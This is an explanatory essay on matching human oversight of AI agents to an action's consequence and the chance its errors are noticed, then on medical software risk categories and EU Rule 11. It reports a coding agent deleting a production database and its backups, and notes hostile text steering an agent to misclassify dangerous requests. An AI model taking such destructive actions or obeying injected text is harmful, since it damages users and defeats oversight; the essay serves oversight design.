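# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the consequence of an action and the chance its errors are noticed

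## What oversight tiers are and what they measure

An oversight tier is a class of actions that all get the same kind and amount of checking. For example, a company in effect has three tiers if it lets a program read any file, logs the files the program edits, and requires a manager's signature before the program pays an invoice. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators of medical software sort programs on a two-way table, and manufacturing engineers multiply ratings to decide which possible faults to deal with first. The newest use of tiers is for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages, rather than only producing text.

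Researchers disagree about what qualifies as an agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in the literature. For oversight, the important feature of an agent is its loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes in an analysis for the Australian government. A language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Surrounding software turns the model's output into real actions, and a designer can add an approval step there. An agent's mistake has usually happened by the time anybody reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person acts on it. One agent task can also produce hundreds of actions that nobody listed beforehand.

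### Why the same check for every action fails

Asking a person to approve every action fails because routine requests use up their limited careful attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, put the share of irreversible actions at 0.8%. At that rate, someone who reviews every action reads about 124 requests for reversible actions for each irreversible one.

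People who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading, which is usually called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from coding agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the practitioners were probably less careful than they said. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

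Some users stop reviewing the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fall in both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

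Cutting the number of requests also has risks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the right number as an open research question, because people approve mechanically when they get too many requests, and when they get too few, the request comes after an irreversible step. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum review load per person and slow the agents down, or add reviewers, when the queue exceeds it. Tiers are a way to allocate this limited review capacity.

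### The ladder of oversight

Checks differ in when they happen and how many actions they cover. From lightest to heaviest:

1. No check. The action runs and leaves no record.
2. Logging. The action runs and leaves a record, which someone may read if trouble follows.
3. Later review of a sample. Actions run first, and a person or a program examines some of them afterwards.
4. Later review of all. The same, with no action left out.
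5. Prior approval. A person or an automatic check must allow the action before it runs.
6. Prohibition. The agent cannot take the action. A person does it, or nobody does.

The biggest step between oversight tiers is from later review to prior approval. Prior approval can prevent an error, while later review can only affect how soon and how reliably someone finds it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore concludes that review after the fact will not be legally sufficient on its own for emails to third parties, payments or changes to live databases if the irreversible outcome leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

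Real systems also use intermediate tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which the software announces an action and gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it. This amounts to prior approval with silence counted as consent, so it protects only against errors that somebody can spot in that time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds two other options, live monitoring and oversight assisted by other AI systems.

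Oversight tiers can be combined. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each action is checked first against a list of prohibitions, which overrides everything else, and then against a list of permitted low-risk actions. A person sees only the actions that neither list covers, so whether they see the right ones depends on the quality of the lists.

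### Four measures of an action

People assign an action to an oversight tier by judging it mainly on four measures. Consequence is how much harm the action does if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the state before the action, how fast, and with how much effort or expense. Decision significance is how far the software's output determines what happens, ranging from providing background information to acting without a person. Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error while they can still do something about it.

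An action's consequence and the chance that someone notices its errors are separate measures, and an action can be high on one and low on the other. The sender of an email may see the wrong attachment the moment it goes out, but nobody can recall the email once a customer has read it. An accountant may never come across a wrong ledger entry, even though correcting it would take only a minute. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a serious error that was easy to notice. In April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

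Reversibility is a property of the action itself. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rightly separates it from the question of who authorises the action, since a manager's signature on a payment does not make the money easier to get back. The paper distinguishes writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from writes that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. A designer can make an agent's work easier to reverse by changing the action, for example by having the agent save a draft for a caseworker to submit instead of filing the document itself.

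Detectability depends heavily on the field. Reid and colleagues note that errors surface quickly in software, where programs can test the output, and slowly in law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. Speed matters because an error noticed only after the harm has set in counts here as unnoticed. People can also notice that something is wrong without finding the mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people look for errors while supervising agents through five tasks each. In 5 of the 40 trials, the person failed to identify an error. In three of those five, the person saw that the result was off but could not find where it had first gone wrong, having assumed that the agent would correct itself later.

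The medical software table pairs decision significance with the seriousness of the patient's situation. A program that lists possible drug interactions in a sidebar and one that sends the prescription to the pharmacy may make the same mistake about the same drug, but a doctor with other sources of knowledge can catch the sidebar's mistake before it affects the patient. This protection lasts only as long as the doctor exercises judgement. If the doctor accepts every suggestion, the program is in effect making the decision, even if its documentation describes its role differently.

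### When prior approval is worth its cost

A short formula shows how the measures combine. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if nobody ever corrects it, k the cost of correcting it in time, and d the chance that someone notices in time. Consequence is L, reversibility enters through k, and detectability is d. If the action is wrong and someone notices, the cost is k. If nobody does, it is L. The expected loss without prior approval is therefore

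q[dk + (1 − d)L].

An irreversible action gets d = 0 however visible its errors are, because noticing them always comes too late. Decision significance has no separate variable, but it affects d. If a person still makes the decision, they may catch the error before it does harm, which raises d.

An approver who catches a share r of the errors has a miss rate of 1 − r. Approval also adds a loss of c per action, which covers the approver's time, the delay, and any correct actions the approver wrongly blocks. The total loss with approval is c plus (1 − r) times the expected loss from errors without it, so approval is worth having when r times that expected loss exceeds c.

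*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. It compares the expected loss from accepting a reading with the cost of review plus the loss from errors that survive review. Under the paper's rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, because losses, review costs and reviewers' effectiveness differ. Review is not worthwhile at any level of confidence if it is expensive enough relative to the loss or leaves enough errors in place. The paper's rule has no term for later discovery, so it treats every accepted error as a full loss, which is the case d = 0.

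Three hypothetical actions show that the missing term matters. Each goes wrong one time in fifty (q = 0.02). The approver catches 80% of errors (r = 0.8) and costs $4 per action.

| Action | L | k | d | Expected loss | Loss that approval prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | $500 | $5 | 0.95 | about $0.60 | about $0.48 |
| Send an email to customers | $5,000 | no correction possible | 0 | $100 | $80 |
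| Post a ledger entry whose errors are silent | $20,000 | $50 | 0.1 | about $360 | about $288 |

The email and the ledger entry deserve prior approval. Deleting the scratch file sounds alarming but needs the least checking of the three, and requiring approval for it would mean paying $4 to save 48 cents. The ledger entry needs the most checking, even though anyone could reverse it for $50. A scheme that sorted actions by reversibility alone would have put it in the light tier with the scratch file.

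The formula also helps in choosing which kind of check to use. If the company reconciles its accounts often enough to raise d for the ledger entry from 0.1 to 0.95, the expected loss falls from about $360 to about $21, a bigger saving than prior approval brings. No amount of later review would reduce the expected loss from the email in this way. If an automatic check could match the human approver's 80% at a cost of one cent, it would be worth using even for the scratch file, so much depends on how well such checks perform compared with people.

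The rule gives a yes or no for each action, so it provides no reason to use the sampling rung. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supplies one. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Errors in unreviewed actions feed into later ones at a rate β, so total harm grows faster than a. The cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). With β = 0, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything if h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. With β above 0, the minimum is at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at the nearest end of the range from 0 to 1, so partial review can be the best policy. In the book's example, about a fifth of actions should be reviewed when the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and nearly all when it is four-fifths. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but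 the model shows why reviewing some low-stakes actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each one alone is less than the cost of reviewing it.

### Where the formula is weak

The most obvious problem is that q and d are seldom known. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given level: 29 for a rate of 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. By the same calculation, the 0.02 in the examples would take 149 consecutive error-free trials, each independent and typical of real use. Zhou and colleagues suggest an easier way to start: take a success rate from published benchmarks and adjust it as the agent succeeds or fails on the job.

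Detectability is even harder to measure, because unnoticed errors leave no record to count. Reid and colleagues point out that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while the subtler ones that companies find internally go unreported. They propose planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This can measure both r and d, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

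Rough guesses may still be enough. With the other numbers held fixed, approval of the ledger entry is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one entry in 3,600 wrong. The threshold is one in 1,000 for the email and about 17% for the scratch file. Someone whose estimate of q was off by a factor of five would still put all three actions in the right tier.

A worse problem is that the approver may miss the same errors that go unnoticed later, since whatever hides a mistake from the accountant in March may well have hidden it from the approver in February. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI systems make errors in patterns that a review of their output does not detect. One reason, given in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), is that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge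 it. In the ledger example, suppose the approver catches 80% of the errors that would have been noticed anyway but only 5% of the silent ones. Approval then prevents about $18 of loss instead of $288. If the approver catches only 1% of the silent errors, the loss prevented is less than the $4 cost.

Srivastava gives the general bound. If one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%, then 2% of errors pass both when the checks fail independently, but as many as 10% may pass when they tend to fail on the same errors. Srivastava would use the whole range of possibilities unless there is evidence that the checks are independent. That seems the right default when a human approver is backed by a human auditor who has the same training and sees the same screen.

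The formula also treats each action on its own, with r and c fixed, although approval fatigue changes both. Every request that a company adds to the approval tier makes people read the others a little less carefully, so the scratch-file prompt costs $4 plus the damage from people reading the ledger prompt less carefully. Nobody has a good estimate of that damage in dollars. The correction cost k also grows when an agent builds on a mistake, because there is more to redo. Zhou and colleagues built a scheduling model around this growth. In a test with 48 people, checks scheduled using the model cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with one check at the end.

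Finally, an expected loss is an average, so it can be small even when the worst case is ruinous. Srivastava does not let a low expected loss justify a prohibited or irreversible harm, and asks for a separate look at a severe but plausible scenario. The top rung of the ladder is for such cases, where no plausible r is high enough.

### How an action ends up in the wrong tier

Even with good measures, actions land in tiers where they do not belong, and it helps to know why, because the repairs differ.

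Honest misclassification is a mistake of judgement, as when a team classifies ledger entries with draft documents because both are editable, without asking who would notice an error. A tier that is too strict blocks safe work and annoys people, while one that is too lax lets dangerous actions through. Finer categories help up to a point, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that a very fine-grained classifier becomes a burden to maintain.

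A stale tier was right when it was assigned but became wrong after a change, such as when the company switches to a new model, connects another tool or widens the agent's permissions without updating the tier. Srivastava proposes listing the components that each piece of evidence depends on. A major change to a critical component then cancels the evidence, and a smaller change requires a review or a new test. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not model a long series of small changes, each too minor to trigger a response. In practice, that may be the more common way for a tier to go stale.

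Standing approvals go stale in the same way. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends tying each one to a specific command or resource and having people re-confirm the riskier ones at set intervals. Sources disagree about what justifies loosening a tier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows software to stop asking for approval of a kind of request once it learns that the user always approves it. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. Their objection seems decisive for any action whose errors are hard to see, since approvals given without reading the requests are not evidence that the actions were right.

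Gaming means describing or altering a system so that it is placed in a lower tier while its risk stays the same. This is easiest under self-classification, where the system's maker or user chooses its tier. A vendor might relabel a recommendation as background information. An employee might split a $10,000 payment into eleven parts to stay under a $1,000 approval limit. With AI agents, people outside the organisation can also game the tiers. AWS warns that hostile text in the material an agent reads could lead a language model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk, and recommends that fixed rules override the model's classification.

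It can be hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake in a single case, because both put a risky action in a light tier. A large number of cases is more informative, because honest mistakes should put systems both above and below the correct tier, while gaming puts them below it and tends to leave a cluster just under a threshold.

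## The four risk categories for medical software

The best-known scheme for sorting software by risk comes from medicine, and it relies on the maker's own description of the software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed it in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), also called N12 after its document number. N12 covers programs that do a medical job without being part of a hardware device, such as an app that diagnoses skin lesions, but not software that drives hardware, such as the code inside an infusion pump. Its categories rank programs by their effect on patients. They have no legal force and prescribe no checks, so each country decides how much scrutiny each category brings.

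### The two axes

The rows of the table show the patient's situation, which N12 classes as critical, serious or non-serious. In a critical situation, accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious situation, accuracy is important to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. The disease progresses at a moderate pace, however, and treatment is not usually urgent. A non-serious situation involves a slow, predictable condition that needs only minor treatment.

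The columns describe decision significance, which here means how much the software's information matters to the healthcare decision. Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action, either by delivering therapy or by identifying the disease. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of an illness. It informs clinical management if it only sets out options or gathers information, and nobody will act on it right away.

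| State of the healthcare situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical situation | IV | III | II |
| Serious situation | III | II | I |
| Non-serious situation | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. The table is equivalent to scoring each row and each column 2, 1 or 0 points and adding the two scores. A total of 4 is category IV, 3 is III, 2 is II, and anything less is I. One step of decision significance therefore counts as much as one step of severity, so software that informs doctors about a critical illness falls in the same category as software that treats a trivial one. Adding points makes sense if every step on either axis multiplies the expected harm by roughly the same factor, but N12 contains no measurements showing that it does.

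If a maker's description of its software covers more than one situation in the table, the software takes the highest category that applies. N12 gives the example of a program that interprets laboratory tests for kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the whole program takes the category of the serious ones. This rule stops a maker from getting a lower category by listing mild uses alongside a dangerous one, but the maker could still leave the dangerous use out of the description.

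If lay users (people without medical training) use the software in a serious situation without support from professionals, the situation counts as critical, which moves the program up a row. The maker must also reconsider the category when a change to the software alters the description.

### Three examples and an insulin calculator that moves

N12's example of category IV is software that analyses brain images from patients with acute stroke. It distinguishes strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, which doctors need to know quickly to decide whether to give a drug that dissolves clots. The situation is critical and the software diagnoses, so it belongs in the top left cell.

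Software that plans radiation treatment is in category III. The patient's condition is just as critical, but N12 counts the program as an aid to treatment because it supplies settings for a separate radiation machine. A wrong setting could do as much harm as a misread brain scan. The one-category difference assumes that somebody will check the plan before the machine delivers the dose.

The category II example is a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out how much insulin to take with a meal from the carbohydrates they plan to eat, their blood glucose and their expected physical activity. N12 classifies the situation as serious and the software as an aid to treatment, which puts the calculator in the middle cell. If its output treated the patient directly, for example by triggering the dose without anybody deciding to take it, the calculator would move one column left, into category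 III.

That move exposes a gap in the framework. N12's definition of treating includes providing therapy through a connection to another medical device, but its scope excludes software that drives a hardware medical device. A calculator that controlled an insulin pump might therefore fall outside the four risk categories just when its errors became most dangerous.

The rule about lay users complicates the example further, because the calculator's users are patients. N12 leaves it in category II without explaining why the rule does not apply. Perhaps the IMDRF assumed that a clinician supports the patient, but the description does not mention one. The possible outcomes are:

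| Who supports the patient | Calculator aids treatment | Calculator treats |
|---|---|---|
| A professional, so the situation stays serious | II | III |
| Nobody, so the situation counts as critical | III | IV |

The same calculation can therefore fall into three of the four categories, depending on its context. This is a strength of the scheme, because context does affect risk. It also means that a few words in the maker's description can change the category.

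### Where detectability went

N12 lists sixteen aspects of software and its use that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including the user's ability to detect erroneous output and how far the user relies on that output. It says that a description of intended use can identify only some of these aspects, and it groups those into the two axes. The other aspects remain important, but they "do not influence the determination of the category". Its example of an excluded aspect is the transparency of the software's inputs, which helps users spot mistakes.

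The definitions of the rows also address whether users can detect errors. N12 says treatment in a serious situation is not normally urgent, "whereby providing the user an ability to detect erroneous recommendations". It says users have the same ability in a non-serious situation because treatment is normally non-invasive. Only the definition of a critical situation allows that users may miss errors, since urgency could affect their ability to reflect on the output. The framework therefore assumes in two of its three rows that users can notice errors, and it requires no evidence that they do.

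The assumption is flawed because people can have time to notice an error without having a reason to look for it. One of N12's category II examples is software that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease. If it gives someone a falsely low score, they have years to discover the mistake, but nothing prompts them to look. Even a stroke ten years later would not reveal it, since some people at low risk also have strokes. An analyst would have to compare scores with outcomes across many patients to find the fault.

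An even odder example, in category III, is a program that listens through a phone's microphone for interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper. N12 places it in the serious row, where the user can supposedly detect errors, but a sleeping user can't notice that the program has missed an interruption.

Putting severity and detectability on one axis hides differences within a cell. Suppose two programs have the same error rate and the same harm from an uncorrected error, and an error corrected in time causes very little loss. If users catch 90% of one program's errors and 10% of the other's, the second has about nine times the expected loss, but the table puts both in the same category. The table also doesn't account for a decline in detection over time, although N12 warns elsewhere that users who get used to software may stop questioning its output. N12 includes that warning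 in its considerations for designing and installing the product, and those considerations cannot affect the category.

A regulator reading a description before a product goes on sale cannot tell how attentive its users will be, and a maker who could earn a lower category by promising attentive users would have an incentive to do so. This is a respectable reason for keeping detectability off the axes, but it supports assuming that errors go unnoticed until somebody shows otherwise. N12 instead assumes in its lower two rows that errors will be noticed.

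### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, restores much of the missing material. It supplements N12 and sets no categories of its own, although EFPIA, which represents the European drug industry, commented on the draft that some readers had taken it for a replacement. N81 is wider in scope than N12 because it also covers software inside hardware devices. It consists mainly of features that a maker should describe and questions about how each could lead to harm.

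One of these features is autonomy. N12's columns mix what the software's output is about with how directly the output leads to action, whereas N81 describes four degrees of autonomy separately:

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the output | When a person can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | It affects care without a user stepping in | Only afterwards |
| Conditionally independent | It affects care directly in some cases and goes to a user in others | Beforehand, but only in the cases that reach the user |
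| Supervised | It takes effect without approval while a user watches and can stop it | While it is happening |
| Non-autonomous | A user weighs it and then decides | Before anything happens |

Other features affect whether the person in the last column would succeed. N81 distinguishes software whose reasoning the user can evaluate, such as a decision tree, from software that gives a partial explanation, such as by highlighting the influential regions of an image, and from software whose reasoning the user cannot evaluate at all. Other factors in N81 are whether users have enough time to review the basis for an output, whether frequent alerts could make them stop paying attention, and whether the software is a single point of failure, meaning that nothing else would prevent the harm if it went wrong.

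In N81's longest example, a program searches electronic health records for adults who may have prediabetes, an early warning stage of diabetes, and shows a clinician everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The clinician can dismiss a false alarm but never sees the patients below the threshold, so missed cases are not shown to anyone. Detectability is therefore high for false alarms and low for missed cases, and a single rating for the whole product would mislead.

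N81 nevertheless concludes that the risks may not have a notably high impact, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to identify it. That seems fair for prediabetes, but the program replaces a manual review of the record, and doctors may look less hard at patients it has not flagged. That would weaken the backup the conclusion depends on. The example also shows how loosely the 2014 columns fit. Its sample description says the program is intended for diagnosis, then calls its output a workflow recommendation. The first phrase fits N12's left column and the second fits its middle column, a difference of one category.

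N81 also compares two programs that relieve pain. One is for cancer patients who are having chemotherapy and also take pain medication. The other is for people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain medication. N12 would probably rank the cancer program higher, because its rows follow the patient's condition. But N81 suggests that the osteoarthritis program could carry more risk, because its users have no alternative if it fails.

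N81 also recommends setting the probability of software failure to 1, which means assuming that the software will fail and asking what happens next, because experts have not agreed on a way to calculate how often software fails. In the formula for expected loss, this replaces the unknown error rate q with 1 and leaves the harm, the cost of correction and the chance of noticing. The assumption prevents a maker from using an optimistic error rate to justify a low category. Its drawback is that it treats a well-tested formula and an unreliable model the same if their failures would have the same effects. This matters less for an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, because some failures are close to certain anyway.

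The second recommendation is to categorize software before taking its safeguards into account, because the category helps determine how closely anyone examines those safeguards. Otherwise, a maker could promise a warning screen, receive a lower category because of it, and then face too little scrutiny for anyone to discover that users click past the warning.

This rule is hard to apply to human review. If a clinician must confirm every output, N81 allows the maker to describe the software as non-autonomous, which suggests a lower risk. If the maker adds the same clinician as a safeguard against errors, the clinician should not count at this stage. N81 gives no test for distinguishing these cases. A cautious regulator could count the reviewer only where the software physically cannot act without one, and treat the reviewer's ability to catch errors as a safeguard that still needs evidence.

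### Rule 11 in European law

Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation gave the N12 table legal consequences. The regulation has four classes, which from lowest to highest risk are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software above class I generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to examine devices. For most class I software, the maker alone declares that it meets the rules.

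Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Monitoring software is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of national authorities' representatives and is chaired by the European Commission, explained in its 2019 guidance that the rule mirrors the IMDRF framework. It added that all medical device software characteristically provides information for medical decisions, which leaves very little software in class I.

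The Commission announced a revision of the guidance in European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). A working copy from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland contains a table that translates the nine IMDRF cells into European classes:

| State of the healthcare situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
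| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells are in class IIa because the table merges N12's categories I and II. The insulin calculator therefore shares a class with a hearing self-test, which N12 puts in category I. The table is only indicative, and it omits class I. The few class I examples include an app that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders and one that predicts fertile days for users who want to conceive. Software for contraception is in class IIb under a different rule, so a fertility calculation could move up two classes if its maker sold it for avoiding pregnancy.

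Merging the lower categories changes what a maker can gain from how it describes its software. In a serious or non-serious situation, describing software that drives decisions as only informing them no longer lowers its class. A maker now gains more by arguing that the software does not inform medical decisions at all, which would move it from class IIa to class I and avoid review by a notified body. The next section covers how makers have used this freedom to describe their software, and a similar boundary in American law.

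The guidance also softens the rule's wording. Read literally, Rule 11 classifies software only by the worst harm a decision might cause, regardless of how much the software contributes to that decision. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer patient informs a decision that could lead to death, which suggests class III. The guidance places such a program in class IIa because it only informs the doctor, a distinction that matches the IMDRF's column axis but is not mentioned in the text of the law.

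Experts who use the same axes do not always place similar software in the same cell. N12 assigns category II to software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat, and category I to software that reads wearable sensors on elderly patients with several chronic conditions and alerts their caregivers to a racing heart or signs of infection. The European guidance assigns IMDRF category III to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a physician. The products differ somewhat in purpose, but hardly enough to explain a spread across three of the four categories. Two careful makers could put the same product in different categories even if both applied the table in good faith.

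European law is stricter with software that takes over the decision. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems, in which the device's own diagnosis largely determines the treatment, in class III. The guidance compares two versions of a cognitive therapy program for depression. The program is in class IIa if a specialist decides on the therapy after reading its output, and in class III if it adjusts the therapy itself based on its own diagnosis. Removing the specialist raises the program by two classes, whereas the insulin calculator in N12 rises by only one category when it starts to treat.

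### The proposal to revise Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of the medical device rules (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). A Commission official told RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, that the aim was to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and avoid classifying it higher than that risk warrants.

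Lawyers disagree about how much would change. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects lower classes for some software, and notes that products moved down to the lowest class would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest, and concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above, even software for non-serious situations.

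In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, the trade association COCIR blames the wording for this kind of uncertainty. It objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" remain too open to interpretation, and offers alternative text. The objection is sound, although manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules. "Inform" and "drive" are the headings of two columns in the 2014 table, so the proposal keeps that axis and its blurred boundaries. The examples of heart software suggest that the trouble would continue. Clearer definitions would help manufacturers and authorities agree on which cell a product belongs in, but would not by themselves separate software whose errors users notice from software whose errors they miss.

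The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records broad support among member states but no agreed position. Several governments were wary of the simplifications' combined effect and wanted a balance between checks before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee later approved a version that largely retains the Commission's text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, and the existing Rule 11 applies until they do.

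## How makers have classified their own medical software

A maker of medical software largely chooses the software's class, because European law classifies software by the purpose its maker states. *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020), an introduction to the rules for developers, explains that the stated purpose also determines whether the software is a medical device at all. A heart-rate counter for runners is not a medical device, but the same counter becomes one if its maker offers it for diagnosing heart disease. Regulators rely on the stated purpose because nobody has used the product before it goes on sale, and the same code can serve a harmless purpose or a dangerous one.

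The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, also relied on stated purpose when it decided that AI note-taking tools are not devices if their makers intend them "solely" for tasks such as transcribing and summarising consultations for a clinician to review. Suppliers previously needed a class I registration to appear on a National Health Service (NHS) list of such tools, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

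### What the lowest class saves

Class I makers must still compile technical documentation and run a quality management system, but no notified body checks either one before sale. Kyhlstedt (2022), in *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, compares the checks:

| What the notified body examines | Class I | Class IIa | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's quality system | Nothing | Audits before sale and every year, plus an unannounced one at least every five years | The same, with an unannounced audit at least every three years |
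| The product's technical documentation | Nothing | A sample of products in each category | Every new product |

Avoiding these checks saves time as well as money. In *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*, Van Laere, Muylle and Cornu (2021) counted only 23 notified bodies accredited under the new regulation, and these had to assess all other medical devices as well as software. Van Laere and colleagues expect makers to seek the lowest class they can get. This is their opinion, but makers clearly have an incentive to do so.

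### Sixty-nine health apps

Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024), in *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, studied how makers had classified health apps with game elements such as points and badges. On 27 July 2023 they listed the top 50 free and top 50 paid apps in the "Medical" and "Health & Fitness" categories of Apple's and Google's stores in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. Removing duplicates and four dead links cut the list from 1,674 entries to 863 apps. One panel of three reviewers found 328 that met a definition of health apps, and another found game elements in 77 of those. The team dropped eight that served only as interfaces for sensors or other hardware, which left 69.

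Four specialists in device regulation, two of whom had worked for national regulators, then assessed every app without conferring. Each chose the likeliest class, from "not a device" to class III, and the team treated three matching votes as a decision. The results were:

| Panel's assessment | Apps |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device, so no approval needed | 32 |
| Device with the right approval | 6 |
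| Potentially on sale without the required approval | 10 |
| Likely on sale without the required approval | 21 |

The last two rows add up to 31 apps, or 45% of the sample. Thirty of them had no device approval. The other was a class I device under Europe's older rules, and the panel expected it to move to class IIa under the current ones. The usual problem was therefore that makers had left their apps unclassified, not that they had picked too low a class. The panel put 23 of the unapproved apps in class IIa or higher, where a notified body would have had to examine them.

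One app let users chat with an "AI doctor" that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Its disclaimer limited it to general health information, but the app presented the doctor as able to advise on particular diseases. When the researchers tested the app, it gave incorrect or harmful advice. The experts' votes on its class ranged from IIa to III.

They disagreed about many other apps too. Freyer and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the share of pairs of judgements that match, and C is the share that would match by chance, then

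kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether an app was a medical device, kappa was 0.40. The panel judged about half the apps to be devices, so two experts would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.40 means that they agreed about 70% of the time. Kappa was 0.37 on whether an app complied with the rules and 0.33 on its risk class. Such values are usually labelled "fair", which is generous for a decision that determines whether anyone checks a product. The panel was unanimous about the class of only 18 of the 37 apps it considered devices or possible devices. For four apps, the votes ranged from "not a device" to class IIb.

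Freyer and colleagues suspect that differing perspectives, ambiguous rules and new kinds of app all contributed to the experts' disagreement. National authorities also disagree, with some refusing to register any app in class I and others accepting such registrations. A different panel might have counted more or fewer than 31 apps, and the ten "potential" cases are especially uncertain.

The study is good evidence that many popular apps lacked an approval that specialists thought they needed, but it does little to explain why. The experts worked mostly from the makers' descriptions, some of which stated no clear purpose, and the researchers suggest that developers may not have known the rules or may have lacked guidance. All the errors were on the lenient side, a pattern that usually suggests gaming but that ignorance can also produce, because a developer who has never heard of device law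 registers nothing and so lands in the lightest tier by default. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence such as internal drafts in which a maker deleted a medical claim but left the code unchanged.

The number of violations also depends on the law. An American expert assessed the 63 apps that were available in the United States and found seven, or 11%, on sale without the required approval. A larger share counted as medical devices there, but most fell in a low class where makers can often declare their own compliance. Fewer apps broke the rules in America because the rules required less, not because the apps were safer.

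### What Europe's old rules allowed

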